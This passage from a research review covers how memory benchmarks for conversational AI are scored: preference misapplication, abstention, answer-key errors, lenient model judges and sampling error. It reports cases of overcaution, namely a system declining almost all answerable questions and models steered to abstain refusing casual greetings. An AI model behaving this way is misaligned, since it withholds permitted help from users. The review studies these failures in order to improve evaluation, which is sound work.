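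These messages gain because the recorded evidence also includes recent messages. Some replies need a recent message from before the last three. The evidence also leaves out recent messages that the reference reply didn't use, and a reply based on the same material as the reference tends to resemble it.

Across the random sample and the added cases, however, 167 messages had a reference reply that used the older evidence. The same replacement raised their scores by 0.455, with an interval from 0.319 to 0.588. Even if every message in the random sample that needed memory had gained this much, those messages would account for only about 13% of the average gain. A developer who looked only at the average could remove all the older evidence and hardly see a difference.

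### Limits of RealCompanion

Ten people who chose one companion app are not a representative sample, and two of them sent or received 73% of the messages. The participants may also have adapted to this companion, for example by repeating things they didn't expect it to remember. The rewriting kept the meaning of the messages but changed the wording, which could make the word searches find more or fewer matches. The researchers couldn't measure this effect without releasing the originals.

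Models also made most of the labels. Another model audited them and found that the first stage's written reason didn't justify the label for 25.8% of 1,533 items. A person who read 40 of the flagged cases agreed with the audit on 34. The reference replies did much better, with a final check rejecting seven of the 1,533. A bad reason doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong, since the second stage checks the evidence separately, but it makes the label harder to verify.

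In a further test, three agent systems described each user's personality and circumstances from the full history. As in MirageBench, the systems' descriptions included more than the reference supported. Their recall was 0.86–0.89, but their precision was only 0.56–0.59. The excess is partly an artifact, because the software that built the reference descriptions cut off long inputs. For the four longest histories, this software had found evidence for 83–94% of the extra personality traits before the cut.

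### Misfires and correct use

The misfire measure comes from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which calls it the misapplication rate. The benchmark tests whether models leave out a user's stored style preferences when they don't suit the task. Each of ten invented users has five preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, stored among about 150 attributes. The model writes formal messages in 39 situations, for example to a tax agent or a loan officer. Bold type might suit such a message, but jokes wouldn't. Three annotators decided which preferences were suitable, and the benchmark includes only cases on which they all agreed.

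The two measures are

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences.

| Model | Misapplication (%) | Appropriate application (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6 | 82.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 34.9 |
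| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 49.8 | 11.3 |

Neither the misapplication rate nor the appropriate application rate means much alone, because a model that never applies a preference gets a perfect score on the first and a model that always does gets a perfect score on the second. The difference between the two rates is zero for both models, and also for one that decides at random. Mistral 7B has the lowest misapplication rate in the table mainly because it applies few preferences of any kind. Gemini 3 Pro is barely more selective than a model that applies every preference.

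All ten models that Yoon and colleagues tested could list the preferences, so these errors weren't failures of recall. The models might not have considered whether a preference was suitable. With a prompt to include suitable preferences and leave out the rest, Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its appropriate application rate fell by only 3.8 points. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell from 41.0% to 21.5%. These results are more encouraging than those from MemSyco-Bench, where a general warning about preferences made personalization worse. But recognizing that jokes don't belong in a letter to a tax agent is easier than deciding whether Mira would want to hear about the practice sheet.

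*RealCompanion* adapts these measures to details about the past. Its appropriate application rate counts any mention of a past detail when memory is needed, even if the detail is wrong or irrelevant. With the ten preceding messages as context, the rate was 47.5%, although in 205 of the 404 cases those messages never mentioned what the user was referring to. A benchmark should therefore also report how often a reply uses the right memory.

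*OP-Bench* (2026) tests only for over-personalization, so its results can mislead. Memory systems scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than the same models without memory. But a model without memory can hardly over-personalize, and GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.94 out of 100 on the fully irrelevant items. The comparison shows that memory has a drawback, but not whether its benefits outweigh it.

An assistant can stay silent when it has no relevant memory and still give useful reminders. *MemoProAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that watches first-person video and speaks up when something it remembers becomes relevant. On 150 clips with the relevant memory removed, an assistant using standard retrieval still spoke on at least 77%, while a version with a gate that decides when to speak spoke on 15%. Removing the gate also lowered the score on ordinary clips by 13.3 points, so the gate helped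 the assistant speak at the right time as well as stay silent.

The misfire rate can also rise as a history grows. Suppose an assistant checks each stored memory separately, and each has a 0.1% chance of looking relevant by accident. With eight memories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.8%. With 2,048, it is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 87%,

if the errors are independent. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) therefore examines how much an assistant can recall at a fixed false-alarm rate as its store grows from 8 to 2,048 memories. A misfire rate from a new user's short history may say little about the same assistant a year later.

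Using memory wrongly can annoy the user, and it can also lead an assistant to assume the user agreed to something they didn't. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether personal agents distinguish what a user agreed to from what the assistant only proposed. With one model, turning on memory increased false assumptions of agreement by 14 points in one agent and 11 in another. If Mira's tutor once suggested daily drills and she never answered, it might later treat the drills as her own plan.

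### Scoring abstention

Measuring abstention requires a similar pair of rates. The usual test is to ask questions that the history can't answer and count how often the model declines. On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, for example, the judge in *Compare Before You Pack* (2026) rejects a reply that invents an answer or repeats the false answer planted as a trap.

A system can score well on unanswerable questions by declining almost everything. The question-answering system in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) declined 34 of 35 unanswerable questions (97%), but it also declined 93 of 95 answerable ones (98%) and got only one of the 95 exactly right. Its abstentions therefore did not indicate whether a question had an answer.

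*MOSAIC* (2026) guards against this by reporting both correct refusals on 139 unanswerable questions and false refusals on 784 answerable ones. A-MBER's scores on items with insufficient evidence would be easier to interpret alongside how often each system abstains when the evidence is sufficient.

Training a model to abstain more could also make it withhold answers in general. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on models' internal activity to make them abstain. Abstention rose to 88–98% on three sets of questions where it was appropriate. It also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on casual conversation openers, which tests made only of questions would have missed. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context.

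A more accurate system isn't necessarily better at abstaining when it should. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 93.9% of the most accurate memory system's errors were specific wrong answers, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate. The most accurate system still gave the fewest such answers overall, because it made fewer errors. But when it was wrong, the user would seldom get any warning.

Even detecting an abstention can be difficult. *RENDER* (2026) reports that its automatic scorer looked for the word "ABSTAIN" only near the start of a reply. If a reply mentioned the correct answer while explaining why it couldn't respond, and abstained at the end, the scorer counted it as correct. Fixing this changed the scores by less than one percentage point.

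### When a memory no longer applies

A preference can be relevant to a request and still be out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models account for this. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. The conversation about the new job never mentions the change in preference. When the user later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, with histories averaging about 163,000 tokens. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed.

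If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% would match the old preference. The share was higher for all 25 models in the main test, averaging 29.2%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right.

On changed preferences, Opus 4.5 was wrong about 48% of the time, and 31% of those errors matched the old preference. It therefore chose the old preference on about 15% of the questions, slightly more than the 12% expected if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Averaged over the models, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most errors can't be due to a failure to update.

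These figures also depend on how Li and colleagues filtered the questions. They kept a question only if five models all answered it wrongly without seeing the history. Five random guessers would all miss a five-option question 33% of the time, but only 9.4% of the candidates passed. The options must often have hinted at the right answer, and in the questions that remain, such hints point to a wrong answer. This explains why ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. With a looser filter, average accuracy was higher, but the share of errors matching the old preference rose to 54.3%.

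A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that models often fail to infer a changed preference even when they have the relevant conversations. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues supplied only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, slightly lower than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

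In the main test, BM25 search lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search returned the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would have (22.1%), since a conversation about a promotion, for example, doesn't resemble a question about being respected or liked.

How much blame the models deserve for keeping the old preference is debatable. On 87% of 60 questions, at least two of three people who read the old preference and the conversation about the event picked the intended new preference. But Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events they had planned led to large changes in several related preferences. So after most events, keeping the old preference would be a reasonable guess. A real assistant could also ask the new chief executive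 whether Socratic discussion still suits them, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow this.

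## How far the scores can be trusted

For most scores in this field, a reader answers questions about dialogues, most of which language models wrote, and a model judge compares each answer with an answer key. The key can be wrong, the judge can be too lenient, and a different reader might do much better or worse with the same evidence. Even without these problems, a test with only a few dozen questions has a wide margin of error.

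### Errors in the answer key

Penfield Labs found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%). Some involve facts that no system could have known. One reference answer is a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned "a red sports car". The car's name appears only in the search phrase for the stock photo. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the reference answer gives the date of the Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Penfield works on its own memory project, so it has an interest in casting doubt on its rivals' scores, but it has published all 99 errors, and anyone can check them against the conversations.

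A perfect system graded strictly against this key would score (1,540 − 99)/1,540, or about 93.6%. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 93.7% for one system in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* Even if that system answered every sound question correctly, it must have received credit for at least two of the faulty ones. It may have repeated the key's mistakes, or the judge may have accepted answers that contradicted the key.

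An error that affects all systems equally lowers their scores without changing their ranking. The speaker errors are worse, because they lower the scores of systems that keep track of who said what. They affect 1.6% of the questions, which is more than the gap between the top two systems in Bao and colleagues' LoCoMo results.

LongMemEval's answer key has had less scrutiny. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) examined questions that one reader had failed and found one clear error in the key, an answer of 15 weeks for two events 81 days apart, and seven debatable answers. In one of the debatable cases, the user has paid $500 for a workshop dated after the day of the question. The key includes the fee in a total of $720, so a reader that leaves it out answers $220 and fails. Chanhnourack originally recorded that the fee appeared nowhere in the evidence, so audits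 need checking too. Because the audit covered only one reader's failures, it can't give an error rate for the whole key.

The best available test of the label for Mira's state is to have several people read her history and choose a label without seeing the answer key, because nobody can check the label against a date or a name. If they split between "withdrawn" and "confident", the item shouldn't have a single correct answer.

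### What the judge lets through

Penfield Labs also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every LoCoMo question and graded these answers with GPT-4o-mini, using prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.8% of the answers that identified the right topic but missed every detail, but it caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

This is partly because some judge prompts, such as the one that *Cognis* (2026) adapted from Mem0's, accept any answer on the right topic. Suppose the tutor promised Mira a practice sheet before her test, and the question is what the tutor promised. The answer "something to help her prepare" could pass because it is on topic, even though it doesn't mention the practice sheet.

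This leniency can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A answers 70% of questions correctly and gives specific wrong answers to the rest, while system B answers 60% correctly and gives vague wrong answers to the rest. If the judge accepts every correct answer, 11% of specific wrong answers and 63% of vague ones, A scores 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.30 ≈ 73% and B scores 0.60 + 0.63 × 0.40 ≈ 85%. The effect of the 63% pass rate depends on how often each system gives vague wrong answers, so Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted.

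Studies that compare judges with people are more reassuring. In *EvalMem* (2026), trained annotators graded 120 randomly chosen answers to questions from three benchmarks, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with them on 96.7%. Some agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If both graders mark 75% of answers correct, they will agree by chance on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. An observed agreement of 96.7% then gives a kappa of 0.91, the value that *EvalMem* reports.

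High agreement with people and a 63% pass rate for vague answers can both be true, because the 120 answers came from ordinary runs, where most answers are either right or plainly wrong. If six of the 120 had been vague and wrong, a judge that accepted 63% of them would have made about four mistakes and still agreed with people on 97% of the sample. *EvalMem* also used a newer judge and a stricter standard, which required an answer to mean the same as the reference. Its result is good evidence that the judge works for systems like the seven it tested, but weaker evidence that it works for a new system that is often vague or one that its developers tuned to score well with the judge.

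Judges are less reliable when they can give partial credit. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) compared a Llama 3.3 judge with human labels on 100 answers.

| Labels | Answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or wrong | All 100 | 93% | 0.85 |
| Correct, partly correct or wrong | All 100 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Correct, partly correct or wrong | 50 from LoCoMo | 72% | 0.58 |

Many of the disagreements were over answers that named the main thing but left out a required qualifier. Awarding half points for Mira's explanations under the rubric requires the same kind of judgment, so small differences in explanation scores deserve little weight.

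Changing the judge usually matters more when systems have similar scores than when one is clearly ahead. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) graded five systems on LongMemEval-S with four judges. The paper's own system came first under all four, scoring 66.8% to 70.0%. But the gap between second and third place was 1.1 points with GPT-4o as judge and 5.0 with GPT-5, and the bottom two systems swapped places under two of the judges.

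A stricter prompt might stop a judge from accepting vague answers. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) prompts its judge to reject an answer that is too vague or misses a key person, place or time. Only a test with deliberately vague answers would show how well this works.

Token F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. It doesn't need a judge, but it penalizes correct answers that use different words. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), token F1 and the judge's score differed by an average of 27.5 points on the same answers. Token F1 also depends on which part of a reply is scored. In one of Chanhnourack's runs on LoCoMo, a richer selection of evidence seemed to raise it by 2.0 points, but the gain disappeared (−0.04 points) when only the final answer line was scored.

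### Judging and reading the same evidence again

Chanhnourack's main study, first published in September 2026 and revised in October, shows how much one result can change. Chanhnourack's company makes Archivist, the memory product tested. For each of the 500 LongMemEval-S questions, Archivist selects up to 16 sessions, and for about half of the questions it adds an index of possible evidence. Chanhnourack kept the selection and the index the same while changing the readers and judges.

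| Reader | Judge | Correct (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-4o | 479 |
| The same answers | GPT-4o again | 478 |
| The same answers | GLM-5.3 | 472 |
| The same answers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 469 |
| Claude Opus 5, second run | GPT-4o | 475 |
| Grok 4.6, two runs | GPT-4o | 476 and 474 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-4o | 474 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-4o | 436 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 93 |

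When GPT-4o graded the same answers again, it changed three verdicts, two from correct to incorrect and one the other way. Chanhnourack compared Archivist with the published score of a system called Chronos, which was 478. Archivist was one answer ahead in its first run, level after the second grading, and three behind in its second run.

The choice of judge changed which reader came first. Opus finished five answers ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol when GPT-4o was the judge, but two behind when Sonnet was. The reversal came entirely from the 30 questions where the right response is to abstain. On these, Sonnet accepted 20 of Opus's answers and GPT-4o accepted 27. On the other 470 questions, Opus scored higher under both judges.

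The reader made the largest difference, with scores from 93 to 479 on the same evidence, but the setups weren't fully matched. Each call to Opus carried about 60,000 characters of unrelated instructions and tool information, and some of the other readers had tools available. Nemotron's collapse could reflect the way it was served as well as its ability. Even so, a score on this benchmark clearly depends on both the memory system and the reader. If two papers use different readers, the gap between their scores doesn't show which memory system is better.

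Chanhnourack also used negative controls, which are cases where a change should do no harm. A proposed verifier, which checked each draft answer and could revise it, corrected three of 12 wrong answers but spoiled 11 of 58 correct ones. At that rate, it would spoil about 90 of some 475 correct answers, and there were only about 25 wrong ones to repair. Chanhnourack had decided in advance to reject any change that spoiled an answer in the control set, and so dropped the verifier.

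A small control set can miss a less common problem. Grok 4.6 at its highest effort setting spoiled none of 60 control answers, then scored only 461 and 465 on the full benchmark. It turned out to spoil about 3.4% of correct answers, and the chance of seeing no such case among 60 is

(1 − 0.034)⁶⁰ ≈ 13%.

About 87 control questions would have reduced this chance to 5%. The high-effort runs also used a different tool setup, so effort alone may not explain the drop. In one case, a web search returned a page that quoted the expected answer. Leaving out the 28 answers from sessions that accessed material outside the prompt didn't change the overall result.

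Other controls tested whether the answers had leaked into the selection step. Shuffling the reference answers or renaming the questions didn't change which sessions were selected, as expected if nothing had leaked. These controls can't rule out overfitting, however. Chanhnourack developed the system on the same 500 questions used to score it, so the score of 479 may overstate how well it would do on new ones.

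### Sampling error

LoCoMo has only 96 open-domain questions. A system that gets 70% of them right has a 95% margin of error of

±1.96 √(0.7 × 0.3/96) ≈ ±9 points,

so its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. With all 1,540 questions, the margin is ±2.3 points.

A comparison between two systems is even less certain than a single score, because both scores have errors. In Bao and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, the best open-domain score is 80.2% and the next best is 76.0%, a gap of 4.2 points, or four questions. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±12 points. Penfield estimates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from noise.

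Two systems usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise test. If b questions were answered correctly only by the first system and c only by the second, the margin for the difference between their accuracies on n questions is about

±1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Opus correctly answered 15 of Chanhnourack's 500 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 10 that Opus missed. The difference is 1.0 ± 2.0 points, so either reader could be better. The difference was clear when GPT-6.1 Sol read Archivist's full package, which scored 474, and a smaller selection of at most ten sessions, which scored 454. The full package gained 23 correct answers and lost three, a difference of 4.0 points (interval 2.2 to 6.0). Of the 23 gains, 18 were on the 34 questions for which the smaller selection lacked some of the marked evidence.

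The calculation needs each system's result on every question, which few papers release. With only total scores, a small but real improvement can be impossible to distinguish from luck.

These formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but LoCoMo's come from only ten conversations. If a system stores one conversation badly, many of its answers about that conversation will be worse. With m questions per conversation and a correlation ρ between results on questions from the same conversation, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). LoCoMo has 154 questions per conversation on average, so even a correlation of 0.01 would widen the margin from ±2.3 points to ±3.6.

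Small categories can also make a system look better at a skill than it is. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best memory system got only two more of the 30 LongMemEval-S abstention questions right than raw search did.

### Dialogue written by models

A larger sample doesn't help if the dialogues are unlike real ones. *EvalMem* tested one part of this problem with DynaMem-Bench, in which a model plays the user and the conversation develops in response to the system under test. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B as the simulated user changed mean accuracy by 0.1 points, and no system's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 points. But both models followed the same plan for which facts to reveal, so the result shows only that the choice of simulator matters little for factual questions. Real users may behave differently, and messages in RealCompanion seldom required information from the distant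 past. The choice of simulator could matter more for Mira, since the way she phrases her messages is part of the evidence.

Human checks of generated material mostly test its consistency, so a dialogue can pass them and still be tidier than real speech. In *EvalMem*, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the dialogues revealed the planned facts and whether the evidence supported the answers, and its judgments matched people's on 97% of 720 checks. Shi and colleagues had two annotators verify 80 generated changes in a user's circumstances, and the annotators agreed on the validity of 97.5%.

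When models write a dialogue, label it and grade the answers, they may all associate withdrawn students with the same way of speaking. The scores would then be high even if real withdrawn students speak differently. Agreement among several models doesn't remove this risk, so people need to check the labels.

Fixed dialogues also test a model on conversations shaped by another system's behavior. A different system played the tutor that forgot the practice sheet, and a better tutor might never have caused Mira to withdraw. Interactive tests avoid this problem. The seven systems tested in *EvalMem* averaged 60.8% on DynaMem-Bench, which is interactive, and 68.1% on LoCoMo, which uses fixed dialogues. The benchmarks also have different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to interaction alone.

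### Simple retrieval against complex memory systems

All these sources of error affect whether elaborate memory systems seem worth building. Bao and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used weak baselines. In 14 earlier papers, they found several baselines that searched over coarse passages, returned few results, or didn't rerank them. Their own baseline, RAW-RAG, is simple but carefully set up, and it never summarizes or updates anything. It cuts the original conversation into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and uses embedding search to find the 128 closest to the question. A second model, the reranker, scores each of these windows together with the question, and the best 15 go to the reader.

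RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and reader. Two of the benchmarks were effectively ties: it led by 0.13 points on LongMemEval, less than one question out of 500, and by 0.65 and 0.95 points on LoCoMo. On MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions from 14 sources, it led the next best system, Memora, by 4.5 and 5.5 points with the two readers. Most of that lead came from questions about conflicting information, where it scored 46% to Memora's 32% with one reader and 54% to 34% with the other. The exception was MEME, a benchmark of changing facts, where MemMachine beat RAW-RAG by 1.5 points and a reader with the full history beat both by more than 18.

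The reranker alone accounts for much of RAW-RAG's lead. Without it, RAW-RAG's score on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.3% to 44.4%, half a point above Memora's. A comparison without this standard step could easily have made Memora, the more complex system, look at least as good. The choice of embedding model mattered even more in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

The table shows how much LongMemEval scores for the same systems vary between papers.

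| System | Bao and colleagues (GPT-4.1-mini reads) | Zhou and colleagues (Qwen3-30B reads) | *EvalMem* (GPT-4o-mini reads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no memory system | 65.6 | 22.2 | – |
| Mem0 | 66.4 | 57.0 | – |
| A-Mem | 71.6 | 47.4 | – |
| SimpleMem | 76.9 | 46.4 | – |
| MemoryOS | 74.4 | – | 55.4 |
| MemOS | 77.8 | – | 65.0 |
| EverMemOS | 83.0 | – | 82.6 |

SimpleMem leads Mem0 by about 10 points in the first column and trails it by about 11 in the second. The papers use different readers, prompts and search settings, so the table can't show which difference caused the reversal. A developer who compares a new score with a rival's published score from a different setup could therefore get a misleading result.

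Neither Bao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues found that elaborate memory consistently improved accuracy. Some processing can still be worthwhile because it reduces how much text the answering model has to read. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original messages and has a small trained model condense the search results once the question is known. It scored 0.85 on LongMemEval while giving the answering model an average of 213 tokens of evidence, about one sixty-ninth of what plain retrieval used. Preparing memories in advance can be slow, however. Processing a conversation of nearly a million tokens took 20 minutes with RAW-RAG and 27 hours with Memora.

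These comparisons mostly use questions that name what to look for, so they don't show how well RAW-RAG would do on items like A-MBER's.

### What a report should state

Penfield Labs asks for full disclosure of the evaluation setup, including the number of runs and their standard deviation. The other problems described here call for further details. At a minimum, a report should give:

- **Reader:** the exact model version, its settings and prompt, and any tools or other text available to it.
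- **History:** what reached the reader, how many tokens it contained, and how the system stored, searched and reranked it.
- **Judge:** the exact model version and full prompt, how many verdicts change when it grades the same answers again, and how often it accepts deliberately vague or wrong answers.
- **Baselines:** no history, the full history where it fits, a well-configured search over the original turns, and gold evidence, all with the same reader and judge.
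- **Intervals:** the number of questions and conversations in each category, at least two runs, and paired intervals for differences between systems. The report should also state whether the developers tuned the system on the test questions.
- **Human checks:** how many answers and reference labels people checked, how the researchers chose them, and how often people agreed with each other and with the judge. Partial credit needs its own figure.

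Releasing the answer and verdict for each question would let other researchers regrade the answers and calculate the paired intervals themselves. For a test like A-MBER, it would also let them count how often a model gets both the judgment and the evidence right.
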